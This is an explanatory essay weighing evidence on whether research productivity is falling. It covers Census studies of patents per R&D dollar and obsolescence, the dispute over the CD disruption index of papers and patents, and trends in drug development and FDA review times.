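Fort and colleagues split the path from research to growth into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth. They matched US patents to the Census Bureau's records of private businesses with employees from 1977 to 2021. Because the patent office takes years to grant a patent, their results stop with applications filed in 2016.

Patents vary greatly in value, so they also counted breakthrough patents and citations from other firms' patents. A breakthrough patent is one whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

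Research spending, adjusted for inflation, rose about 2.9-fold over the period, but patents rose faster, so by the 2010s firms obtained about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar as in the late 1970s. Citations per dollar also rose. Breakthroughs per dollar rose steeply around the personal computer and internet boom, then fell sharply, and ended somewhat above where they began.

Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices, while Bloom and colleagues divided it by skilled wages. This difference doesn't explain the result, because skilled wages have risen faster than prices, and dividing by them would make patents per researcher rise even more.

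They then compared each firm with itself over time. In the late 1970s, doubling a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 20% more patents, and by the mid-2010s with about 39% more. This is only a correlation, since a firm with a promising line of work may both spend more and patent more. But that would explain the trend only if the effect of such promising periods had grown over the decades.

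In a third test, Fort and colleagues checked whether firms patented less over time at a given level of research. They tried 18 combinations of patent and research measures and found a clear long-term decline in only two. But one of those two is the most obvious combination, granted patents against R&D spending, and they acknowledge that it gives some support to the view that patents have become harder to get. Part of this decline may come from how the estimates are calculated, because when the estimated effect of research rises, the estimate for everything else has to fall to fit the same number of patents. For the same reason, the rising effect of research doesn't by itself prove that research became more productive.

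### The clash with older counts

Economists had long believed that patents per researcher were falling. Robert Evenson, Samuel Kortum and others found that the number fell in the United States and other countries, and Benjamin Jones used this finding to support the burden of knowledge theory.

Fort and colleagues see the same fall when they look only at companies listed on the stock market. These companies produced fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start, though citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose even among them. Listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63% to 55%, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70% to 30% as firms in software, wholesale and professional services took their place. Studies of listed companies or manufacturers therefore miss a growing part of American invention.

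The choice of firms also affects the new figure. Fort and colleagues could calculate patents per R&D dollar only for firms in the government's R&D surveys. Those firms accounted for 65% of patents at first and 59% later. According to Ando and colleagues, the surveys mainly covered large manufacturers before 1992, then added small firms and more industries. If the added firms patented more per dollar, the average would rise even if no firm had improved.

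Comparing firms with themselves reduces this problem. As a further check, Fort and colleagues replaced R&D spending with the payrolls of R&D laboratories, then of professional and management offices, and finally of whole firms. The effect of payroll on patents stayed flat or rose in nearly every case. But payroll is a crude measure of research, because professional offices employ lawyers and accountants as well as engineers.

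The Census results also can't show whether ideas became harder to find in the middle of the century, because the series starts too late. A study of 128 firms by Jerry Hausman, Bronwyn Hall and Zvi Griliches found that the effect of research on patents weakened between 1968 and 1974, just before the series begins. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy go back to the 1930s.

### Easier patents and weaker patents

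Patents per research dollar may have risen because patents became easier to get. In 1982 Congress created a specialised court for patent appeals, and patents later spread to software and business methods. If ideas per research dollar fell by a third while firms went from one patent per idea to 1.5, patents per research dollar would stay the same (2/3 × 1.5 = 1).

Fort and colleagues include a separate term for each five-year period so that legal changes affecting all firms alike don't distort their estimates of what extra research brings a firm. But these terms also absorb any fall in ideas common to all firms, so easier patenting could hide such a fall.

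Firms also take out patents to block competitors, and these patents need not contain much of an idea. Fort and colleagues therefore ignored firms' citations of their own patents, because such citations may reflect many overlapping claims. The breakthrough measure should help too, because a firm can't easily make later inventors adopt its wording. However, it compares each patent with the average for its year, so it would miss a decline in novelty that affected all of a year's patents equally.

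Secrecy can make patent counts misleading in either direction. The counts leave out inventions that firms keep secret. But if firms now patent inventions they would once have kept secret, patents will have risen faster than ideas.

### Do patents still bring growth?

Fort and colleagues found that the growth advantage of firms that patent more has increased, whereas it should have disappeared if patents had come to contain less innovation. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. This is good evidence that patents are still worth having, but sales per worker can also rise because a firm charges higher prices or moves its factories abroad.

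Patenting firms as a group nevertheless grew much more slowly after 2002. Fort and colleagues divided these firms' sales growth into the parts predicted by patents, by employment and by everything else. The table averages their results, in percentage points of growth over five years. It leaves out 1987 to 1992 because adding finance to the Census data inflated growth in that period.

| Source of sales growth | 1982–2002 | 2002–2017 |
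|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Employment | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| Everything else | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 12.7 | 3.3 |

The contribution of patents to growth fell a little, while growth unrelated to patents nearly disappeared. Fort and colleagues conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find.

But "everything else" includes the effect of other firms' ideas. A better chip helps every firm that buys computers, yet this method links a patent only to its owner's growth. If each invention now does less for other firms, the method counts that loss under "everything else" and not as a decline in what ideas contribute. Fort and colleagues themselves suggest that such spillovers may have weakened.

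The essay in Asterisk attributes the slowdown to markets. It cites Ryan Decker and others, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before but that less productive firms gained market share. It also cites the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' study, which found that the stock market value of the average patent has fallen, and takes this as a sign that markets no longer reward good ideas. Investors could equally be paying less because the average idea is a smaller improvement, or because rivals will soon overtake it.

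### When one firm's advance wipes out another's

Ando and colleagues think rivals now overtake each other much faster. They linked manufacturing firms' research spending to the total factor productivity of the firms' plants from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly observations. They then calculated how much extra revenue a firm earns each year from an extra dollar of accumulated research.

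| | 1977–1991 | 1992–1999 | 2000–2007 | 2008–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant productivity gain that goes with doubled research spending | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Yearly return on accumulated research, assuming 15% becomes obsolete each year | 8.8% | 5.8% | 21.6% | 23.5% |
| Estimated share of research that becomes obsolete each year | 12.3% | 8.0% | 23.9% | 31.5% |

The productivity gains are nearly the same when Ando and colleagues use only the differences in research spending that tax credits predict. So the trend probably isn't just a result of firms spending more when they expect to do well.

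They infer the rise in obsolescence partly by elimination. A firm should keep spending on research until the last dollar earns just enough to cover its cost, which includes interest and the value research loses as it becomes obsolete. Interest rates and the after-tax price of research both fell, so if returns rose, obsolescence must have risen.

Ando and colleagues base their direct estimates of obsolescence on how firms respond to competitors. Firms do less research when rivals in the same industry do more, and this response has grown stronger. They interpret the response as fear of being overtaken and calculate obsolescence from it. The method is indirect and the estimates are imprecise. If the first and last estimates are independent, the 19-point rise between them is only about twice its standard error.

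Private returns can rise while total progress stalls. In a simple example, two firms each sell $50 million worth of pumps a year, and each spends $4 million on research. The first makes its pump 5% more efficient, and the second makes its pump 4% more efficient.

If customers stay with their usual supplier and pay in proportion to efficiency, the firms' sales rise to $52.5 million and $52 million, and the average pump improves by 4.5%. If customers can easily compare pumps and all buy the better one, the first firm's sales rise to $105 million, and the second firm, which spent $4 million on its pump, sells nothing. The first firm then gains $55 million instead of $2.5 million, or 22 times as much, but the pumps sold improve by only 5% instead of 4.5%.

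Neither firm can stop doing research, because it would lose all its customers. Both may spend more each year without pumps improving faster. An economist comparing the two firms would still find that research pays extremely well. Ando and colleagues' estimates have the same limitation, because they remove whatever affected all plants in a given year. So they can show that research puts a firm further ahead of its competitors even if the whole industry is advancing more slowly.

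Firms must also spend part of their research budgets replacing research that becomes obsolete. A firm with $100 million of useful research must spend $12.3 million a year to maintain it if 12.3% becomes obsolete each year, and $31.5 million, or 2.6 times as much, if 31.5% does. US firms' research spending rose about 2.9-fold, so replacement could have absorbed most of the increase. In a July 2025 revision, Ando and colleagues argue that higher obsolescence slows the build-up of useful research and so reduces its contribution to productivity growth.

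This argument works better for a firm than for a whole economy. When Lotus's spreadsheet overtook VisiCalc in 1983, VisiCalc lost its lead but customers got a better spreadsheet. This kind of obsolescence slows total growth only to the extent that firms duplicate each other's work or improve on each other by smaller steps. Ando and colleagues accept that replacing old products with better ones raises productivity, but argue that faster replacement across the economy can still lower total growth for a time.

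The estimated rise in obsolescence also doesn't fully explain the rise in returns. Ando and colleagues compare this 19-point rise with the rise in returns calculated at a constant rate of obsolescence, which is 10 to 32 points depending on the rate. But if obsolescence changed, the calculation should use different rates for different periods. With 10% in the first period and 30% in the last, close to their own estimates, the return rises from 6.4% to 48.3%, about 42 points. Either something else also raised returns or some of the estimates are wrong.

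### Counting ideas and measuring growth

The Census studies conflict with Bloom and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Fort and colleagues count patents per research dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. Suppose each research dollar yields 1.5 times as many patents as before, but the stock of patents has quadrupled. Ideas have then become easier to find by the first measure but harder by the second, because each dollar adds only 0.375 times as much to the stock in percentage terms (1.5 / 4).

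Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and add that the percentage growth of the total patent stock has risen. But research spending rose 2.9-fold, so percentage growth per research dollar still fell unless percentage growth rose by at least as much.

Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity were falling by 8 to 10% a year, as Bloom and colleagues report for private firms, managers would have noticed and cut their research budgets, but spending grew. But spending more can make sense even when each improvement is smaller, if the market is growing. Making a product 1% better is worth about ten times as much to a firm with $10 billion in sales as to one with $1 billion.

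The findings on chips and crops are harder to explain away. Weak competition doesn't easily explain why it takes more research to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Farmers might not plant better seeds, but the Asterisk essay offers this only as a hypothetical example. Both Census teams accept that research can become less productive within a single field. Fort and colleagues suggest that applied research yields diminishing returns as a technology matures, until basic research opens up new fields.

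Across the economy, the gain in total factor productivity per researcher has fallen, even in absolute terms. If patents per researcher have risen, the gain per patent must have fallen too. The two sides disagree about whether each patent contains a smaller advance or the economy makes worse use of patents, and counting patents can't settle that.

### If the Census results hold

The burden of knowledge theory would lose one of its supports, but the evidence that inventors start later, specialise more and work in larger teams would remain. Fort and colleagues point out, however, that Jones used a model to connect these trends to growth and did not show in the data that they reduced output. The Census records suggest that patents per research dollar rose over a period that includes most of the years he studied.

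That is puzzling given Jones's own figures, in which the average patent had 35% more inventors at the end of the 1990s than in 1975. If patents per researcher also rose 1.5-fold, the average researcher must have contributed to about twice as many patents a year (1.5 × 1.35 ≈ 2), though this is rough because the periods don't match exactly. Researchers may have become much faster, perhaps thanks to computers and better instruments, in which case tools outweighed the burden. Or each patent may cover less than it used to, in which case the burden could be as heavy as Jones believes.

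A heavier burden of knowledge could also slow the spread of ideas between firms. Specialists who know little outside their own area may struggle to use other firms' inventions, so lagging firms may take longer to catch up. The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the decline in American business dynamism to lagging firms catching up more slowly. But as the essay in Asterisk notes, their model doesn't identify why this happens, and market power or regulation could also be responsible.

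## Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Counting patents gives an invention that opens a new field the same weight as a minor improvement. Citations may help tell them apart. If a discovery makes older work obsolete, later researchers should cite the discovery and stop citing the older work. The CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017, measures how far this happens. A 2023 study in *Nature* reported that average scores had fallen sharply, for papers since 1945 and for patents since 1980. Critics have since traced much of the fall to gaps in the databases, and both sides published their arguments in *Nature* in August 2026.

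### How the index works

The calculation starts with every later paper that cites either the paper under study or one of its references, usually within five years of publication. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

A paper is as disruptive as possible, with a score of 1, if everyone cites it without its sources, and purely consolidating, with a score of −1, if everyone cites it together with them.

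Suppose ten later papers cite a paper, its references, or both. The table shows the paper's disruption score with and without its reference list in the database.

| | List present | List missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the paper (N_F) | 5 | 7 |
| Cite the paper and a reference (N_B) | 2 | 0 |
| Cite only a reference (N_R) | 3 | 0 |
| CD index | (5 − 2) / 10 = 0.3 | 7 / 7 = 1 |

Without the reference list, the two later papers that cite both the paper and its references are counted as citing only the paper, and the three that cite only its references drop out of the calculation. The score rises from 0.3 to 1 even though the actual citations are the same. Any work with no references in the database scores 1 once a later work cites it.

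### The decline in the 2023 study

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, calculated the index for 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010. They took the papers from Web of Science, a commercial database, and checked their results on another 20 million papers from four other collections. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced earlier models, scores 0.62. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, also led to a Nobel Prize, but it scores −0.22 because later researchers kept citing the theorems.

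Average scores fell in every field. The table gives the smallest and largest percentage declines among papers and among patents.

| | First year | Score in first year | Score in 2010 | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, social sciences | 1945 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Papers, physical sciences | 1945 | 0.36 | 0 | 100% |
| Patents, computers and communications | 1980 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 79% |
| Patents, drugs and medical | 1980 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 92% |

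The percentages make the decline look more complete than it is. Zero is the middle of the scale, so a "100%" decline means the average physics or chemistry paper went from somewhat disruptive to neutral. The number of highly disruptive works stayed nearly constant, but their share shrank because the number of other works grew so much.

Park and colleagues link the decline to researchers drawing on a narrower range of existing knowledge. Over time, papers and patents cited less diverse work, older work, and more of their authors' own work. Those that did so also tended to be less disruptive. This fits the narrowing of expertise that the burden of knowledge theory predicts. *In search of innovative potential*, a 2024 review of such measures, lists the longer training needed to reach the frontier among the possible causes. But a more direct test gave mixed results, with growth in a field's stock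 of earlier work associated with less disruptive patents but more disruptive papers.

Park and colleagues also argue that the decline is too similar across fields to be a result of fishing out, since different fields would be unlikely to use up their easy ideas at the same time. This argument is reasonable, but a database flaw affecting all fields would also make the declines similar.

Some of Park and colleagues' evidence doesn't depend on citations. Between 1945 and 2010, the ratio of different words to total words in paper titles fell by between 76% and 88%, depending on the field. This is weak evidence, because the ratio falls automatically as the number of titles grows and more words are repeated. The change in verbs is more interesting. "Produce" and "determine" were common in titles in the 1950s, but "improve" and "enhance" had replaced them by the 2000s. Park and colleagues acknowledge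 that it is hard to classify a word as disruptive without its context.

### Works without references

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that a bug in the plotting software had hidden every work that scored exactly 1 from the study's charts of individual scores. The yearly averages still included these works, about 972,000 papers and 142,000 patents. When they removed these works, the decline almost disappeared for papers and became much smaller for patents.

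Most of these works had no references in the databases. In SciSciNet, a database that Holst and colleagues used to examine the papers more closely, 97% of papers with a score of 1 had none. Among patents with that score, 78% had none. The share of such entries in each year's total shrank over time, so the average score would have fallen even if nobody had changed how they worked or cited.

Holst and colleagues then checked the original documents for random samples of 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Nearly all the perfect scores in the samples were therefore errors.

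Park and colleagues tried to adjust for changing citation habits with a regression that included each work's number of references. But the regression assumed that each additional reference has the same effect, when in fact the score jumps at zero references. When Holst and colleagues added a separate adjustment for works with no references, the estimated decline shrank from 0.16 to 0.04 for papers and from 0.37 to 0.16 for patents. In their preprint, they conclude that the falling averages reflect improving records instead of declining disruption. That claim is stronger than these results support, especially for patents.

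### The reply, and the exchange in *Nature*

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, ran the critics' regression on their own Web of Science papers and found that scores still fell by 0.082. For patents the decline was 0.155, almost exactly the critics' figure. In the 2023 study, average scores for papers fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so roughly a fifth of the original decline for papers remains. Part of the difference comes from the regression's other adjustments, such as the one for the number of references.

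The two sides therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that most of the decline among papers goes away but some remains. They disagree about whether the remainder is large. Park and colleagues point out that 0.082 is about the gap between an average paper, at 0.040, and a Nobel-winning one, at 0.131. That gap seems large partly because the scores bunch closely together. Even Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on a scale that runs to 1, so a small change in score will move a paper past most others.

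They also tried the scores that come with SciSciNet, which exclude papers without references. When they ranked papers by these scores, the average rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same kind of scale, team size rose by 28 points and the shift towards citing older work was 13 points. So the decline is not trivial, though ranks too can change a lot when scores are close together.

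Another dispute concerns random citations. Holst and colleagues shuffled the citations between works while keeping each work's number of references and citations, and average scores declined almost as they had in the real data. Park and colleagues answer that the shuffling preserves the number of papers that cite only a work's references (N_R), so a similar decline is to be expected. When they drop N_R from the formula, the real scores fall but the shuffled ones stay flat. However, the shuffled scores would be flat whatever had happened to the real ones. After a random shuffle, hardly any papers that cite a work also cite one of its references. The number that do (N_B) is therefore close to zero every year, which keeps the shuffled scores near the maximum of 1. A separate regression that adjusts for each work's score in the shuffled data still shows a decline, and this is better evidence.

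Park and colleagues have a good answer to the hand check of 100 papers. Only 48 of the papers appear in Web of Science, and 45 of those have their references there. The 2023 study had excluded the other three, two because they were not in English and one because it was not a research article. So the hand check reveals more about errors in SciSciNet, where the share of works without references is nearly three times as large, than about errors in Web of Science, the database behind the original result. Their answer doesn't explain why removing the papers that score 1 also flattens the Web of Science averages. Park and colleagues argue that some of those papers belong in the data, because truly new work may have little to cite.

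The critique appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026, nearly three years after the team submitted it, according to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works. Its title says that flaws in the data "can partially drive" the decline, whereas the preprint's title calls them the decline's "hidden drivers". The university's announcement makes the stronger claim, quoting research leader Vincent Ginis as saying that almost the entire decline disappears. He adds that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

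Park, Leahey and Funk (2026) replied in the journal the same day. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, they used the critics' own data, measure and statistical model and still found a large decline. They also report that one in five works in the critics' sample is not research, but items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which by nature cite nothing. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the dispute over data continues. Holst says his team reconstructed how the original study used Web of Science and that the critique holds there too, while Funk says they did so improperly.

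### Patents from before 1976

Patent references are missing for a simpler reason. In *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2026) accept the CD index as a measure but show that the 2023 study ignored all citations to patents from before 1976. For example, a 1980 patent that cites 13 patents, all from between 1958 and 1974, has no references in the study's data. A 2003 patent cites 11 patents, the oldest from 1987, and the data include all of them.

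When Macher and colleagues restored the older citations, the average score for 1980 dropped from 0.39 to 0.09, while the 2010 average stayed at 0.05. This shrank the decline from 0.34 to 0.04, so the missing citations accounted for 88% of the original decline. They also tested this explanation by moving the cutoff. When they ignored everything before 1986 or 1996, a similar steep fall began in the years after the new cutoff.

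This probably also explains much of the decline of 0.16 that both sides in the *Nature* dispute found for patents. Their adjustment covers patents that lost every reference, but a patent that lost nine out of ten also tends to get an inflated score. The omission may also affect the evidence on narrowing. If the study left out pre-1976 patents when it calculated the age of cited work, no reference counted for a 1980 patent could be more than about four years old, and the average age would have risen over time whatever inventors did.

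Leaving out citations to patent applications distorts the later years in the opposite direction, by making recent patents look more disruptive than they are. Under a 1999 law, the patent office publishes applications 18 months after filing, so inventors often cite an application before it becomes a patent. With both corrections, the average score falls slightly until 2005 and then stays flat. Macher and colleagues also find that the number of highly disruptive patents has grown since 1980, particularly since 2008.

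### Longer reference lists

Scores can also fall when the records are complete, because authors now cite more work. Suppose the paper in the earlier example had ten more references. One of the five papers that cited it alone might also cite one of the added references, and another twenty papers might cite the added references but not the paper. The score would drop from 0.3 to (4 − 3) / 30, or about 0.03, though the paper's findings would be the same. Either change alone would lower it to 0.1. According to *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026), some researchers leave N_R, the number of papers that cite the references but not the paper, out of the formula because it seems to dominate the scores.

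Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that this "citation inflation" should lower the average score over time. The Economist reports that, in their reanalysis, disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. Their sample begins in 1995, after the steepest part of the reported decline, so it can't show what happened before then. The 2023 study adjusted for longer reference lists and still found a decline, but its data still contained the missing-reference errors.

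### A hundred other studies

INSEAD's announcement says that more than 100 independent studies have documented declining disruptiveness. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, a February 2026 preprint by Wu, Wu and colleagues, lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors, and the list includes their own reply to Holst. It also includes several exceptions, such as the work of Macher and Petersen and a study that found rising disruption in fetal surgery.

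The studies are less independent than their number suggests. Wu and colleagues found most of them by collecting papers that cite four well-known articles on the index, so the sample is bound to include many researchers who already use the method. At least 27 of the studies used SciSciNet or Microsoft Academic Graph, the database it was built from. If SciSciNet is as unreliable as Park and colleagues say, studies that use it can't strongly support their position either, though those that exclude works without references avoid its worst problem.

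The studies that use no citations are more valuable, because missing references can't explain the declines they found. One analysed the wording of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines by comparing the features of car models and mobile phones, or the sound of Brazilian forró music. But a young product line nearly always looks more original than a mature one. The first phones a company sells have few predecessors to resemble, so a decline within one kind of product may be normal as it matures, and not a sign that innovation in general has slowed.

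### Citations, discoveries and products

Even if the CD index is measured perfectly, its average can fall while scientists make as many disruptive discoveries as before. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, of which ten score 0.5 and the rest score zero. The average is 0.05. If the field later publishes 1,000 papers a year and ten still score 0.5, the average falls by 90%, to 0.005, although the number of disruptive papers hasn't changed. The share of papers that are disruptive has fallen, which is closer to a decline in research productivity than to a slower pace of discovery.

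A low score also doesn't mean that a discovery is unimportant. David Baltimore's Nobel-winning 1970 paper on viruses scores −0.55 because it developed earlier findings on how genetic information passes between DNA and RNA. *Breaking down the relationship between disruption scores and citation counts*, a 2024 study of physics and computer science, found that the most-cited papers tend to be less disruptive. The index takes no account of a paper's content, as *Citations Are Late* (2026) points out. Scores could fall simply because search engines make older work easier to find and cite.

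Disruption scores are even less closely tied to practical progress. A 2005 Monsanto patent on a soybean that resists the weedkiller glyphosate scores −0.85, about as consolidating as a patent can be. Yet the soybean combined that resistance with higher yield and immunity to many diseases, and crops usually improve through such combinations. Given the same citations, a drug patent would score the same whether the drug reached patients after five years, after fifteen, or never.

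## Does development take longer in medicine and other science-heavy fields?

Records of how long medicines take to reach patients are unusually good because companies need official permission before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. In the United States, the regulator's review of new drugs has become much shorter since the 1980s, but the trials before it seem to have become longer, so the time from first human trial to approval has stayed at about eight years. The path from basic discovery to approval takes decades, but researchers have measured it in too many different ways to show a trend.

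### From discovery to approval

Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues (2008), quoted in Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research*, examined treatments that had been claimed effective in a clinical study published between 1990 and 2004 and cited at least 1,000 times. They traced each treatment back to the first paper or patent on making or isolating the substance. The median gap between that paper or patent and the clinical study was 24 years, and the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years.

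This lag is measured up to a famous study, which may not coincide with the treatment's approval. The sample also includes old substances for which new benefits were claimed, such as vitamin E, which had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s reported implausibly large benefits. The median lag was 44 years for treatments that later research wholly or partly contradicted and 17 years for the rest, so 17 years is probably the better guide to how long a useful treatment took.

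McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, measured the path to approval for 138 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2010 to 2014. For each drug, they counted the papers published over time on its target, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. Such counts usually follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then exponentially, and then levelling off. The researchers dated the start of research on a target to the point where growth accelerated most, and called the target "established" when exponential growth ended.

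The curve fitted research on the targets of 102 drugs. For the median target, research began to grow rapidly in 1974 and became established 25 years later. The drug was approved 36 years after the rapid growth began, and trials took only about eight of those years.

This figure is higher than others mostly because it counts from an earlier starting point. A study by Eder and others counted from the publication that identified the target or a promising compound, and found a median of 22 years for first-in-class drugs approved between 1999 and 2013. For the 40 drugs in both samples, McNamee and colleagues' statistical starting point was on average 12 years earlier.

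The closest thing to evidence of a trend is the difference between Eder's median of 22 years and an older mean of 25 years, which the economists Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson calculated for 21 important drugs introduced between 1965 and 1992. This difference doesn't reliably show that development got shorter, because a few very slow drugs can raise a mean much more than a median. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, a review of such studies, gives a range of 11 to 67 years for Cockburn and Henderson's drugs. The studies in that review also measure from different starting points, including a patent, a first publication and a finished clinical trial.

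As a science ages, its products can draw on older discoveries, so the average lag counted backwards from approval can also rise even if each new discovery reaches the market as fast as ever. A drug approved in 1970 could hardly have rested on forty years of molecular biology, because the field was not that old. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) found that targeted and biological cancer drugs were first approved an average of 44 years after research on their targets began to grow rapidly. We can't infer from that average whether today's discoveries will take as long.

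All these figures also leave out discoveries that never reach practical use. Of 101 very promising findings that leading basic science journals published between 1979 and 1983, only five had led to a licensed treatment by 2003.

### From first human trial to approval

Companies normally test a drug on people in three phases. In Phase I they mainly check safety in a small group, in Phase II they look for signs that the drug works, and in Phase III they test it on many more patients. They then apply for approval.

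Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020), in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018*, found that the time from permission to begin trials to approval stayed at about eight years from 1983 to 2017. Over the same period, FDA review fell from more than three years to less than one. The rest of the process, which includes the trials, must therefore have grown by about two years, from roughly five to seven.

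Direct measurements also show longer trials, though the size of the increase varies. In *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK*, Ward, Hammond and colleagues (2015) timed the clinical development of 48 antiviral drugs and compared the results with an American series by Kenneth Kaitin and Joseph DiMasi.

| Drugs | What the clock covers | Earlier average | Later average |
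|---|---|---|---|
| All new drugs, US (Kaitin and DiMasi) | Trials only | 5.7 years (1980s) | 6.4 years (2000s) |
| HIV drugs, US (Kaitin and DiMasi) | Trials only | 2.3 years | 5.0 years |
| Antiviral drugs, UK (Ward and colleagues) | Trials only | 3.5 years (1981–1992) | 6.5 years (2004–2014) |
| Antiviral drugs, UK (Ward and colleagues) | Trials and review | 4.8 years | 7.6 years |

The antiviral figures exaggerate the general trend. Only seven of the British drugs date from before 1993, and regulators approved early HIV drugs without large trials because patients were dying and had no alternative, so part of the later increase is a return to normal practice. Kaitin and DiMasi found an increase of only about eight months across all American drugs. A third team, led by Salomeh Keyhani, found no increase in trial times among drugs approved between 1992 and 2001.

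The British trend also disappears when Ward and colleagues sort the drugs by the year trials began instead of the year of launch. Both methods are biased. When drugs are sorted by launch year, the early ones can look unusually quick, because an HIV drug launched by 1987 could not have spent ten years in testing. When they are sorted by the year trials began, the late ones can look unusually quick, because a drug that entered trials in 2008 appears in the data only if it had finished by 2014. The true trend probably lies between a steep rise and none.

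*The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) used records of more than 50,000 research projects to see which phases had changed in length. Phase III lengthened steadily from the 1990s to the early 2010s. Phase II lengthened in the 2000s and then stopped lengthening, and Phase I became shorter in the latest period. The study excluded any phase that lasted more than four years so that old and recent projects were treated alike, and it may therefore have missed some of the lengthening among the slowest projects.

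More recent figures show no clear change in total development time. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 8.3 years for 405 drugs approved between 2010 and 2020, and the median stayed stable throughout. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* examined 340 drugs approved from 2015 to 2022. Those in a programme meant to speed up development took a median of 7.0 years, including review, and the others took 8.3.

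### The regulator's review

Review is the only stage that has clearly become faster. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* (Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and Powers, 2024) measured review times for 1,355 drugs approved between 1980 and 2022. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and spend the money on reviewing their applications. Each later row of the table begins with a new version or renewal of that law.

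| Approved | Median review time |
|---|---|
| 1980 to October 1992 | 26.6 months |
| To November 1997 | 18.5 months |
| To June 2002 | 12.2 months |
| To September 2007 | 10.0 months |
| To July 2012 | 10.0 months |
| To August 2017 | 10.6 months |
| To the end of 2022 | 8.1 months |

Most of the reduction in review time came in the first ten years. With reviews down to eight months, there is little time left to cut, so faster reviews will soon be unable to offset longer trials. By contrast, Britain's review times for antivirals showed no significant trend, averaging 16 months in the earliest period and 13 in the latest.

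### One product, several lags

The same drug can seem to have been developed quickly or slowly, depending on when development is counted as starting. Trikafta, a treatment for the inherited lung disease cystic fibrosis, is one of the fastest-developed drugs in Brown and colleagues' data. The first messenger RNA vaccine against COVID-19, from Pfizer and BioNTech, was developed even faster. Messenger RNA carries instructions from a cell's genes for making proteins, and the vaccine uses it to make cells produce a harmless piece of the virus.

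| Start of the clock | Trikafta, approved October 2019 | COVID-19 vaccine, authorised in the US December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Early science | 43 years (research on the protein takes off, 1976) | 59 years (discovery of messenger RNA, 1961) |
| Knowledge of the specific target | 30 to 35 years (discovery of the faulty gene, mid- to late 1980s) | 11 months (publication of the virus's genome, January 2020) |
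| Human trials | 2.9 years (permission for trials, December 2016) | Under 8 months (first trial, April 2020) |

The vaccine was developed quickly partly because much of the science was ready. Researchers showed in 1990 that mouse muscle could make proteins from injected messenger RNA, and in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a chemical change that made the molecule much less likely to provoke inflammation. Governments also promised to buy doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and companies overlapped stages they normally run in sequence. The virus was so common that a trial with more than 40,000 volunteers could produce an answer within months. The US authorisation was for emergency use, and full approval followed in August 2021. A vaccine for a rare disease could use the same science but would have none of the other advantages.

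Drug development can look slower when measured from the year research on the target took off, yet faster when measured from the first trial, as it does for cystic fibrosis. Kalydeco, the first drug to act on the same faulty protein as Trikafta, won approval in 2012, 36 years after research on the protein took off in 1976. Trikafta took 43 years. But Trikafta's newest ingredient spent 1,043 days in clinical development, while each of the company's earlier cystic fibrosis products spent more than 2,000. Brown and colleagues attribute the shorter development time to the company's experience and to less uncertainty about what the regulator would want.

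### More money for each drug

Drug research has become far more expensive even though the time in trials has changed little. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion dollars of inflation-adjusted industry research spending fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. They called this trend Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards).

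The number of new drugs approved each year didn't fall. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* shows that approvals fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug grew. Companies could afford this because their profits grew too, though research spending grew faster. It was about half of the industry's profits in the early 1960s and now exceeds them.

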